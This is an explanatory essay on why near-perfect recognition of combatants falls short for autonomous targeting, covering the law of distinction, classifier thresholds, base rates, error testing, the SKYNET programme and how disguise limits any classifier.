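# Why near-perfect recognition of combatants is not enough for autonomous targeting

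## Who may be attacked, and how a machine tells people apart

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, but governments disagree about whether to permit their use against people. One objection is that even a weapon that could tell combatants from civilians with near-perfect accuracy would kill too many civilians, because civilians usually far outnumber combatants. Another part of the objection is that combatants who dress and act as civilians would make the weapon less accurate anyway. Whether the objection is right depends on whom the law allows soldiers to attack and on what a machine measures when it classifies people as targets or not.

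### Lawful targets and protected people

The rule of distinction in international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, allows a party to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The clearest example of a combatant is a soldier in a state's armed forces. Soldiers other than medics and chaplains are lawful targets because they belong to those forces, whatever they are doing, so the enemy may shoot them even while they are sleeping or eating.

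In wars within states, it is harder to tell who may be attacked because armed groups seldom publish membership lists and often wear no consistent uniform. The usual test is whether a person's continuing job in the group is to fight. Someone with that job is a lawful target for as long as he keeps it, while the group's fundraiser or propagandist remains a civilian. Some governments treat membership itself as sufficient, so people already disagree about the rule a machine would have to apply.

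Other civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the common reading, an act amounts to direct participation if it is likely to do military harm to one side, causes that harm directly, and serves the other side. Driving ammunition to a gun position qualifies, but making it in a distant factory does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as custodian of this body of law, gives a harder example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He stays protected if he steals for personal gain but is a lawful target until the act is over if he steals to help the enemy, and a camera would record the same theft in either case.

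"Fighter" here means a soldier, an armed-group member with a fighting role, or a civilian while he takes a direct part in hostilities. A fighter becomes protected again once he is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. This can happen within seconds, and the signs can be ambiguous. The law prescribes no single gesture of surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk. A wounded man may lie unconscious, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines for help. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, he is presumed to be one under a treaty rule.

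Whether a person may be attacked depends on their role, conduct and intent. Sensors detect only heat, shape, movement and sound, from which these must be inferred. Uniforms are the law's partial remedy, because they make a fighter's status visible to a camera as much as to a sentry. They help only where fighters wear them, and a uniform does not show whether its wearer has surrendered.

Human soldiers cannot observe intent either. They infer it from outward signs and from what they know about the place and its people, and the ICRC concedes that they already find these judgements hard. The examples do not prove its further claim that nobody could reduce such judgements to numbers for a machine to apply. A classifier can be useful without grasping intent if it detects signs that accompany intent reliably enough, and that reliability has to be measured.

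### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition given at the start is a version of what Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch share this view. It concerns two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it, so a drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because the victim's weight sets it off without further action by the person who laid it.

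Lundgren and Wood consider the standard view too broad to be of much use in debate. Narrow definitions have caused trouble too. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then announce that it possessed no autonomous weapons. The wording that government experts settled on in Geneva in 2026 stays close to the American definition and adds that the engagement results in loss of life. (In November the states concerned gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on such weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).)

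With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video, picks the target and steers. Both armies in Ukraine now routinely use an arrangement between that and full autonomy, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that an operator finds and designates a target, and software stays locked on to it for the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Such a weapon falls outside the definition because a person still chose what to hit. So does a decision-support system, which proposes targets for a person to approve or reject. A weapon under live supervision meets the definition if it can carry out the attack without waiting for the supervisor.

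These differences are hard to detect from outside. A drone with last-mile autonomy and one that selects its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer, as Hindustan Times points out, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision.

The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. People must therefore make any judgement about who is a lawful target before then, when engineers build the system and a commander decides where and for how long to switch it on.

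### From sensor data to attack

Every autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a general description of what it is meant to strike. For a mine, the profile is a weight on a pressure plate. Software meant to recognise fighters needs several more steps, and a typical design would work roughly as follows.

A camera produces a grid of brightness values many times a second, and a thermal camera does the same for heat. One program marks the parts of the image that probably contain a person. A neural network (a program whose internal settings engineers have fitted to thousands of labelled examples) then reduces each marked part to a list of numbers called features. Some features may correspond to things a person could name, such as a long thin object at shoulder height, the outline of a helmet, or people walking in a spaced file. Many others don't, and are in the list because they correlated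 with the label "fighter" in the training images. People assigned those labels on whatever grounds they had.

The network uses the features to compute a single score, say between 0 and 1. A higher score means the person more closely resembles the fighters in the training pictures. It is safe to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that the person is a fighter only if the developers have compared the scores with known cases, in surroundings like those where the weapon will operate.

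The last element is the threshold, a score that people set in advance. The system treats anyone who scores at or above it as a target. An officer using a decision-support system would then review the result, whereas an autonomous weapon goes on to attack, perhaps after another automatic check, such as whether the person is inside the permitted area.

The ICRC gives the example of two soldiers, one laying down his rifle and raising his hands, the other about to shoulder his rifle and fire. The two movements could produce similar sensor inputs, and the system might then give both men similar scores. Better sensors and more training examples of surrender might let the system tell these two apart, but the ICRC doubts that any general profile could cover all the signals people use to show that they are protected.

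### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Such software can misclassify a civilian or other protected person as a fighter, which is a false positive, or a fighter as a civilian, which is a miss. Suppose a weapon observes 20 fighters and 80 civilians. The base rate, which is the share of fighters among everyone observed, is then 20 per cent. The table gives invented but plausible results for the same software at three threshold settings.

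| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters classified as fighters | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| Fighters classified as civilians (misses) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Civilians classified as fighters (false positives) | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Civilians classified as civilians | 64 | 72 | 79 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 90% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Precision | 54% | 69% | 92% |

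Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are right. At a threshold of 0.5, the software classifies 18 fighters and 72 civilians correctly, or 90 out of 100 people. Sensitivity is the share of fighters it classifies as fighters, 18 out of 20. Specificity is the share of civilians it classifies as civilians, 72 out of 80. All three are 90 per cent.

Precision is the share of people classified as fighters who really are fighters. The software classifies 26 people as fighters, and 18 of them are, so its precision is 69 per cent. If the weapon attacked all 26, nearly a third of its targets would be civilians. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the software, so a manufacturer cannot give a single figure that applies everywhere.

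Moving the threshold does not change anyone's score. Lowering it adds both fighters and civilians to the target class, and raising it removes both, which is why false positives in the table fall from 16 to 1 as misses rise from 1 to 8. This trade-off is unavoidable as long as the two groups' scores overlap, and they will overlap if a farmer with a long-handled tool on his shoulder can score higher than a fighter with a pistol under his coat. To reduce both errors together, engineers have to separate the two groups' scores, for example with a better sensor or better training examples.

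Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides whose risk to accept, before any of the 100 people is in view. At 0.9 the weapon spares seven civilians whom it would have attacked at 0.5, but it also lets six more fighters go free, and they may kill someone the next day. Defenders of autonomous weapons reasonably argue that a soldier who hesitates over a doubtful figure may die, whereas if a drone holds its fire, only the drone is at risk. An army could therefore set the machine's threshold high and accept that more fighters will escape.

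Accuracy alone does not show the trade-off between misclassifying civilians and missing fighters. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases accuracy by only one percentage point, but it reduces the number of civilians wrongly classed as fighters from eight to one. Software that classed everyone in this crowd as a civilian would be 80 per cent accurate and find no fighters.

The table also depends on knowing the true status of all 100 people. Organisers of a trial can arrange that, but in war a person's status can change. When one of the 20 fighters drops his rifle and surrenders, he joins the protected group, and a correct classification becomes a false positive even if his score has not changed.

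### Where armed forces use such weapons now

Current uses of autonomous weapons mostly avoid these difficulties because the targets are objects. The ICRC reports that militaries typically direct these weapons at incoming missiles, radars and warships, which are military objectives by nature. They mostly do so where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch. A radar stays a lawful target from one minute to the next. But the range of targets is widening. The same article describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which software aboard a small drone ranked several objects on a snow-covered range, selected an armoured engineering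 vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. A standby pilot did not have to intervene.

Larson (2026) reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* on 25 August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. This still appears to be true, though two cases make it less certain.

In the first case, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no radio link to an operator flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, and three people died. Hindustan Times takes this account from a New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian officers and on specialists who had examined the wreckage. Irtafax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні* reports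 that two weeks after the investigation appeared, nobody had independently confirmed that the weapon was fully autonomous. Even if it was, its software was searching for objects, and nothing suggests that it classified the three victims at all.

The second case does involve people as targets. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* relays the details. Ten quadcopters flew to a stretch of the front with instructions to destroy whatever their recognition software detected. The operators had no video and could not stop them. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but no footage of the attack exists. In mid-August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill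 in Ukraine* (2026) still included the caveat "if confirmed".

If Kokhanovskyi's account is accurate, the test shows little about whether a machine can tell fighters from civilians. He said that everything found in the area would die, so only the choice of area could have protected civilians. He also said that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that officials are discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule.

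## What a 99 per cent accuracy rate means in lives

A system that correctly recognises 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians makes few mistakes by most standards. But in a city where one person in a hundred is a fighter, half of the people it picks out as targets will be civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly identify 99 of the 100 fighters and mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilians for fighters.

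### When fighters are rare

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a system's precision from its sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the base rate. The false-positive rate is the share of civilians whom the system classifies as fighters, or 100 per cent minus the specificity.

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

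The part before the division sign is the share of everyone observed who are fighters and are flagged as fighters by the system. The part after it is that share plus the share who are civilians but are also flagged as fighters.

Suppose a city holds 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. A system that classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly would flag 990 fighters and 990 civilians, so half the people it flags would be civilians. If engineers cut the error rate for civilians from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the system would still flag 99 civilians, or one in eleven of the people it flags. For civilians to make up only 1 per cent of that group, the system could flag no more than ten of them, or about 1 civilian in 10,000.

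The table shows how precision changes with the base rate when sensitivity stays at 99 per cent.

| Base rate | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

Even 99 per cent accuracy may be optimistic. According to The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024), a good developer might reach 95 per cent accuracy in tests of a civilian application, while a mediocre one would get 70 per cent from the same data. With sensitivity and specificity both at 95 per cent, the system in the example would flag 950 fighters and 4,950 civilians.

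Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a fighter than a civilian. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, shows that at a base rate of 1 per cent this ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct. By the study's estimate, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, has a ratio of 4.3. If a tool with that ratio were used at the same base rate, about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. Recognising a rifle is easier than predicting a crime, and a camera may do far better than COMPAS, but a ratio of 99 is still hard to reach.

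People are bad at this kind of reasoning and often ignore the base rate, a habit identified by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) repeats a classic question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so someone with a positive result has roughly a 2 per cent chance of being ill.

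The mistake is easier to make when people use one term for both figures. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a system classifies non-targets as targets, but later uses the phrase for the share of proposed targets who are civilians, such as two out of ten. In the city above, the system flags 1 per cent of civilians, but civilians make up 50 per cent of the people it flags. An official who hears that a weapon has "a 1 per cent false-positive rate" needs to ask which of these two figures the manufacturer measured.

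An army may also have too few weapons to attack everyone its software flags. With 50 single-use drones, it can attack about 50 people, and if only half of those flagged are combatants (50 per cent precision), about 25 of the people attacked would be civilians. That share might be lower if the drones first attacked the people with the highest scores. Precision therefore matters most when weapons are scarce, but when they are plentiful, the scale of the harm depends on how many civilians are in view. This calculation leaves out bystanders killed by the explosions.

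### The same software at the front

On a stretch of front line with 1,000 fighters and 10 civilians, the system would be no more accurate than in the city and would again flag 990 fighters. It would also flag 1 per cent of the civilians, which is on average one civilian for every ten such places.

This supports a complaint in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a legal defence of autonomous weapons, that critics ignore how armed forces actually develop and deploy them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, similarly concedes that militaries could probably use such weapons lawfully in limited situations where no civilians are present, such as undersea, and against military vehicles. The base-rate objection depends on where a weapon is used, and it has almost no force where civilians have left.

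Some of the soldiers at the front are also protected. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are wounded or trying to surrender. They wear the uniform and may still have a rifle beside them, so software that has learned to recognise soldiers will tend to give them high scores. If it recognised that half of them were out of the fight, it would still flag the other 25, or 250 times the expected number of civilians. Developers who measured the false-positive rate on civilians would not detect these errors.

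### Looking at the same person again

The examples so far assume that the system classifies each person once, but a drone on patrol may see the same people many times a day. Suppose that it wrongly flags a civilian on 0.1 per cent of looks, and that each look is independent. The chance that a civilian gets through 30 looks without a flag is 0.999 to the power of 30, or about 97 per cent, so the system flags about 3 per cent of civilians at least once. In the city of 100,000 people, that is some 2,900 civilians instead of 99, and precision falls from 91 per cent to about 25 per cent.

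Engineers could use repeated looks to protect civilians by requiring a second flag before the weapon fires. If errors were independent, two given looks would both be wrong only once in a million times.

Real errors are not independent, because whatever misled the software usually remains in view. The Strategist's article gives the example of people digging a drainage ditch, whom the software can mistake for soldiers digging a trench. They will look much the same a minute later, and thirty frames from one second of video add little to a single frame. If the software made the same error about the same person every time, thirty looks would flag only the original 99 civilians, but a rule requiring two flags would protect none of them. Real systems fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so repeated looks endanger fewer extra civilians than the independent calculation suggests,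 but requiring two flags also protects fewer. The risk also falls more heavily on particular people. Software that wrongly flags civilians 0.1 per cent of the time on average can still flag a particular farmer almost every time he goes to work.

A system could instead require many different signs to coincide, but this gives less protection than one might expect. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a surveillance system that checks 1,000 signs, where an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing each one. The chance that he shows 15 signs specified in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who shows at least 15 of the 1,000, the chance rises to 0.0226 per cent, because the average innocent person already shows five and there are so many ways to reach 15. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would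 flag about 226, more than twice the rate of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier example. This calculation assumes that the signs are unrelated, but people who often change address may also often change phones, and such links make high counts more common.

### The same software in every weapon

Errors can also be correlated between people, and this matters most when an army puts identical software in all its weapons. If the average false-positive rate among the city's 99,000 civilians is 0.1 per cent a day, and errors about different people are independent, the daily number of civilians flagged will nearly always lie between 70 and 130.

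Suppose instead that the software has a hidden fault. It flags no civilians on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day fresh snow changes the background and it flags 10 per cent of them. The average is still 99 a day, but all 9,900 are flagged on the day of the snow, because every weapon makes the same mistake. Tests that never included snow would have shown no errors.

For a given average error rate, positive dependence between people makes a system less likely to flag at least one innocent person, although Pollanen writes the opposite. The software in this example flags at least one civilian practically every day if its errors are independent, but on only one day in a hundred if they come from the shared fault. However, dependence makes the system more likely to flag very many people at once, which is worse for a weapon.

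Soldiers can also share errors, for instance when a whole unit receives the same false briefing, but each soldier still looks for himself. An army could reduce the danger from shared software by using different models in different weapons or by limiting how many weapons it releases at once. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every weapon they can still reach, though the harm done before then depends on how quickly someone notices the fault.

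### How sure to be before attacking

None of this settles how high a probability should be high enough. One answer comes from comparing the harm of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *b* the benefit of stopping a fighter and *c* the harm of killing a civilian. An attack brings an expected benefit of *p* × *b* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *c*. The benefit is greater only if

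*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If killing a civilian is as bad as stopping a fighter is good, the weapon should attack whenever the person is more likely than not to be a fighter. If it is ten times as bad, the probability that the person is a fighter must exceed 91 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent. In the city, the system with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity flagged as many civilians as fighters, so anyone who approved attacks on everyone it flagged would be treating a civilian's death as no worse than a fighter's escape. At 99.9 per cent specificity, the system flags ten fighters for each civilian, so the attacks break even when a civilian's death counts ten times as much.

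Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) say in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that commanders who cannot be certain may act once the evidence passes a threshold and inaction seems riskier than action, and that higher humanitarian risk calls for stronger evidence. Requiring stronger evidence means missing more fighters. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows every sign in the target profile is a real target 99 per cent of the time, but only half of the real targets show every sign, so requiring every sign would miss the other half.

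The *p* in the formula is the probability that the particular person the weapon is about to attack is a fighter. Precision is an average over everyone the system flags, including people whose very high scores leave little doubt. Someone who barely crossed the threshold is less likely than the average to be a fighter, so a group with 91 per cent precision can include people who have only a 60 per cent chance of being fighters. If a civilian's death counts ten times as much as stopping a fighter, the weapon should hold fire against them.

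The benefit of an attack also varies. Stopping a man who is about to fire on a crowd is worth more than killing one who is asleep. The benefit of attacking now should also be compared with that of waiting. If a drone can watch for ten more minutes without endangering anyone, little is often lost by waiting. This gives machines an advantage over frightened soldiers, provided the extra minutes bring new evidence. The formula also allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a civilian's death, which many lawyers and philosophers would not accept.

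### Thirty thousand trials without an error

Suppose a government requires a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000 and has to find out whether a weapon meets that requirement. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that the software makes no errors in *n* independent trials on civilians is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 trials, this is about 5 per cent. Software with a higher error rate would pass even less often, so a perfect result over 30,000 trials shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

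The statistical rule of three estimates how many error-free trials are needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an error rate is below a given limit. The number is about three divided by the limit. A limit of 1 in 100 takes 300 trials, 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A single error during the test raises the last requirement to about 47,000. Software that meets the limit can also fail the test. A system that wrongly flagged 1 civilian in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error.

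Running 30,000 trials need not be difficult, since a computer can classify that many recorded images quickly. Making the trials independent and representative is much harder. A thousand frames of each of 30 people are closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000. To be representative, the images also need to show civilians doing what they do in a war, such as digging shelters and carrying the wounded, in the light and weather in which the weapon will operate.

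Even a representative test goes out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how the data used to train and test a system can stop matching the conditions it works in, for example because an army changes its uniforms. The Strategist's article adds that after a few weeks of combat, an enemy may drop the behaviour the software relies on. Retraining the software to keep up can change everyone's score, so strictly speaking the developers must then repeat the test.

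### What the SKYNET slides show

Published figures from a real programme allow the same calculation. In SKYNET, the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a June 2012 presentation about it, which The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces. The analysts scanned about 55 million "selectors" (phone identifiers). There were probably fewer users, because one person can have several phones or SIM cards.

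The analysts had the phone identifiers of only seven known couriers. They held back each one in turn, trained a model to tell the other six from ordinary phones, and checked whether it could find the seventh. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision rules. For comparison, the analysts used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. At a threshold where the model missed half the couriers, which the analysts accepted, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. When they added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

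Across 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent means 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008 per cent means 4,400. The slides give no total number of couriers. If they used 1,000 of the phones, which is probably a generous guess, the model would find 500. Couriers' phones would then make up 0.5 per cent of those flagged at the higher error rate and about 10 per cent at the lower. Even at the lower rate, which is better than 1 in 10,000, most flagged phones would be false alarms because fewer than one phone in 50,000 would belong to a courier.

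The rates themselves are uncertain. The false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent represents eight phones in a sample of 100,000, which is consistent with anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across the country. With only seven couriers to find, a detection rate of a half is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a tenth to nine tenths. The analysts had also chosen the additional training examples partly for their "interesting" travel patterns, and travel was one of the things the model measured. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* cites a critic who considered random forests a good method but thought the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

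Of the 500 phones the model scored highest, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, but called their results preliminary. The status of the other 479 phones is unknown, and a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier.

An error rate can be no more reliable than the judgements about who belongs in each group. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reported. He had travelled to interview al-Qaeda's leaders, including Osama bin Laden, for his work. The NSA's analysts labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. If his denial was true, the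 model had flagged an innocent man, but under the analysts' label he would count as a correct identification.

The slides do not show that SKYNET killed anyone. They record no strikes and give no rule for turning a score into a target, and the 4,400 false alarms are an estimate of wrongly flagged phones, not deaths. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but this does not establish what part SKYNET's scores played. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the programme chose targets by itself, and more likely that its output was one source among several. A second SKYNET presentation fits that view, since it lists the courier models beside several other analyses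 and includes a stage called "analytic triage".

### When intelligence comes first

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly object that a sensible commander would not let one search a whole city. He would use informants, intercepted calls and reconnaissance to find a place where many of the people are fighters, and switch the weapon on only there. If half the people in a compound are fighters, software with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity has a precision of 99 per cent. A small area also contains fewer civilians to misclassify. The example assumes a 1 per cent base rate, which nobody has shown to be typical of the places where armies would use such weapons.

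To raise the base rate from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the intelligence must have a likelihood ratio of 99, which means it must separate fighters from civilians as well as the software does. Informants, however, have no tested false-positive rate. If the intelligence is weaker and raises the base rate only to 10 per cent, about one in twelve of the people the software flags will be a civilian.

The calculation also assumes that the intelligence and the software make unrelated mistakes. According to The Intercept, Zaidan already had a watch-list number when SKYNET flagged him, for reasons not given in the slides. If the reason was his meetings with al-Qaeda's leaders, the same reporting trips could have led to both the number and the high score. An officer who treated the two as independent confirmation would then have counted the same evidence twice. A drone's camera would avoid this particular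 problem if the original suspicion came from phone records, because it would capture different signs.

Intelligence can also go out of date. Suppose that a compound holds 20 fighters and 20 civilians at dawn, and that by noon 15 fighters have left and 60 more civilians have come to a market inside. The base rate of fighters has fallen from 50 to 6 per cent, and the software's precision from 99 to 86 per cent. The expected number of civilians it flags has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, while the number of fighters it could stop has fallen from 20 to 5. If the weapon had no radio link, its commander could not call it back when the market opened.

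## Why disguise limits any classifier

Test results for targeting software go out of date when fighters change how they look or behave, and they have strong reasons to do so. If a fighter dresses and works like a farmer, a camera may record nothing that distinguishes him from a real one. In that case, no software can identify him as a fighter from the footage, however well it was trained.

### Two people, one image

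If a disguised fighter and a farmer give the camera the same image, a classifier gives them the same score, so any threshold makes both men targets or neither. More training can only change the score they share. Software that chose at random would attack both equally often. Real images are never identical in every pixel, but a man's height or shirt colour does not help identify him as a fighter if it is just as common among farmers.

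The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with given data. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains that it is zero only if the data separate the two groups completely. To calculate it, one takes each kind of observation, finds the probability that a person who produces it belongs to the less likely group, and averages these probabilities over everyone observed.

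Suppose a village holds 1,000 civilians and 50 fighters, 40 of the fighters wear civilian dress, and a drone can see only clothing. Of the 1,040 people in civilian dress, 40 are fighters, so the best guess is that each is a civilian, and that guess is wrong 40 times. Everyone in uniform is a fighter, so the drone makes no errors about them. The Bayes error is therefore 40 out of 1,050, or 3.8 per cent.

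A weapon that attacks only people in uniform is 96.2 per cent accurate, the highest accuracy possible with the same data. Yet it misses the 40 fighters in civilian dress, who make up 80 per cent of all the fighters. To reach them, the army would have to attack everyone in civilian dress, which would kill 25 civilians for each disguised fighter.

People seldom know the limit outside an invented village. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out that developers may then pursue an accuracy that their data do not allow. Training a network to withstand small changes to its input does not raise the limit either, since the Bayes error also restricts the accuracy that anyone can certify for such a network, according to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). If a manufacturer claimed 99 per cent accuracy from clothing alone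 in this village, a buyer with even a rough estimate of the limit could tell that the test must have differed from the village, perhaps because most of the actors playing fighters wore uniforms.

Human soldiers face the same limit when they see only the same video, so the objection applies to a drone pilot almost as much as to an autonomous weapon. A soldier at a checkpoint can collect more data by questioning a man, searching him, or holding him until someone who knows him arrives.

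### When fighters learn what the software looks for

Suppose the drone can also observe behaviour, and that half of the disguised fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians leave the village after dark. Software that uses this cue flags 20 disguised fighters and 20 civilians. If the fighters learn of the cue and only 10 per cent of those in disguise still leave after dark, the software flags 4 of them and the same 20 civilians. The table also includes the ten fighters in uniform, whom the weapon attacks in every case except the first.

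| Whom the weapon attacks | Fighters attacked (of 50) | Civilians attacked (of 1,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 95.2% |
| People in uniform | 10 | 0 | 96.2% |
| People in uniform or showing the cue, before fighters adapt | 30 | 20 | 96.2% |
| People in uniform or showing the cue, after fighters adapt | 14 | 20 | 94.7% |
| Everyone | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |

Adding the cue leaves accuracy at 96.2 per cent, because the weapon stops 20 more fighters but also kills 20 civilians. When the fighters adapt, accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but the weapon now kills five civilians for each disguised fighter it stops, up from one, and is less accurate than a weapon that attacked nobody.

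Repeating the test on civilians would not reveal the problem, because they still show the cue 2 per cent of the time and specificity is still 98 per cent. Sensitivity has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent among the disguised fighters. To measure that fall, the developers would need a fresh sample of these fighters, who are trying not to be found. The army might notice that its software was flagging 24 people in civilian dress instead of 40, but officers might well prefer to think that most of the disguised fighters had left the village, which would cause a similar drop.

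Fighters can adapt without a copy of the software by comparing the men who were killed with those who were not. If the software targets men who go out at night, for example, men who stay in will make up a growing share of the survivors, even if nobody works out the cue. Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) gives an example of adaptation from Kenya in the 1950s. The Mau Mau, a movement that fought British rule, at first made seven cuts on each new member, but soon stopped because the cuts made members too easy for the police to recognize.

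Civilians can adapt as well. If half of those who go out at night stayed home, the software would flag 10 civilians instead of 20. But some people, such as midwives, cannot always wait until morning, and a public warning about the cue would also reach the fighters.

### Cheap and costly cues

Computer scientists call this contest strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant studies it and may alter his features to win acceptance, but he incurs a penalty for doing so. Jury wants to classify him by what he was before he altered anything. In the village, the army is Jury, and a person wins acceptance if the weapon takes him for a civilian.

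Contestant gets 1 if he is accepted and minus 1 if he is rejected, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains him 2. He will make the cheapest change that achieves this if it costs less than 2. In the simplest version of the game, Jury knows the true status of every possible input, so she could classify every input correctly if Contestant did not respond to her classifier. Her best possible accuracy when he does respond, which Hardt and colleagues call the "strategic maximum", may be well below 100 per cent. This loss is in addition to the one from identical data, because it occurs even where everyone's original features differ.

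How much accuracy a classifier loses to disguise depends on what people must give up to change each feature it uses. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if an admissions office counted books, parents could buy some that no one reads. Disguise is harder for a spammer who wants people to click on a link to malicious software, because deleting the link to get past a filter leaves little reason to send the message.

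A fighter can change his clothes, walking pace and hours of movement and go on fighting, but he would find it harder to mount an ambush without carrying a machine gun to it. When discovery means death, he will accept almost any inconvenience that still lets him fight, so the cues most likely to last are the ones he cannot drop without giving up the attack. Those cues are mostly visible just before and during an attack. A weapon that relied on them alone would threaten fewer civilians, but it would not attack fighters for most of the day.

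Cues that are hard to fake can also encourage real changes in behaviour. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that the classical theory treats gaming as changing features without changing the true label. Disguise fits this description, since a fighter in a farmer's shirt is still a fighter. But if he leaves his group for good, he becomes a civilian and the weapon should spare him. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes that such a real change usually takes more effort than gaming. A weapon that reacted only to attacks would give fighters some reason to stop attacking, while one that reacted to clothing would encourage them to change clothes.

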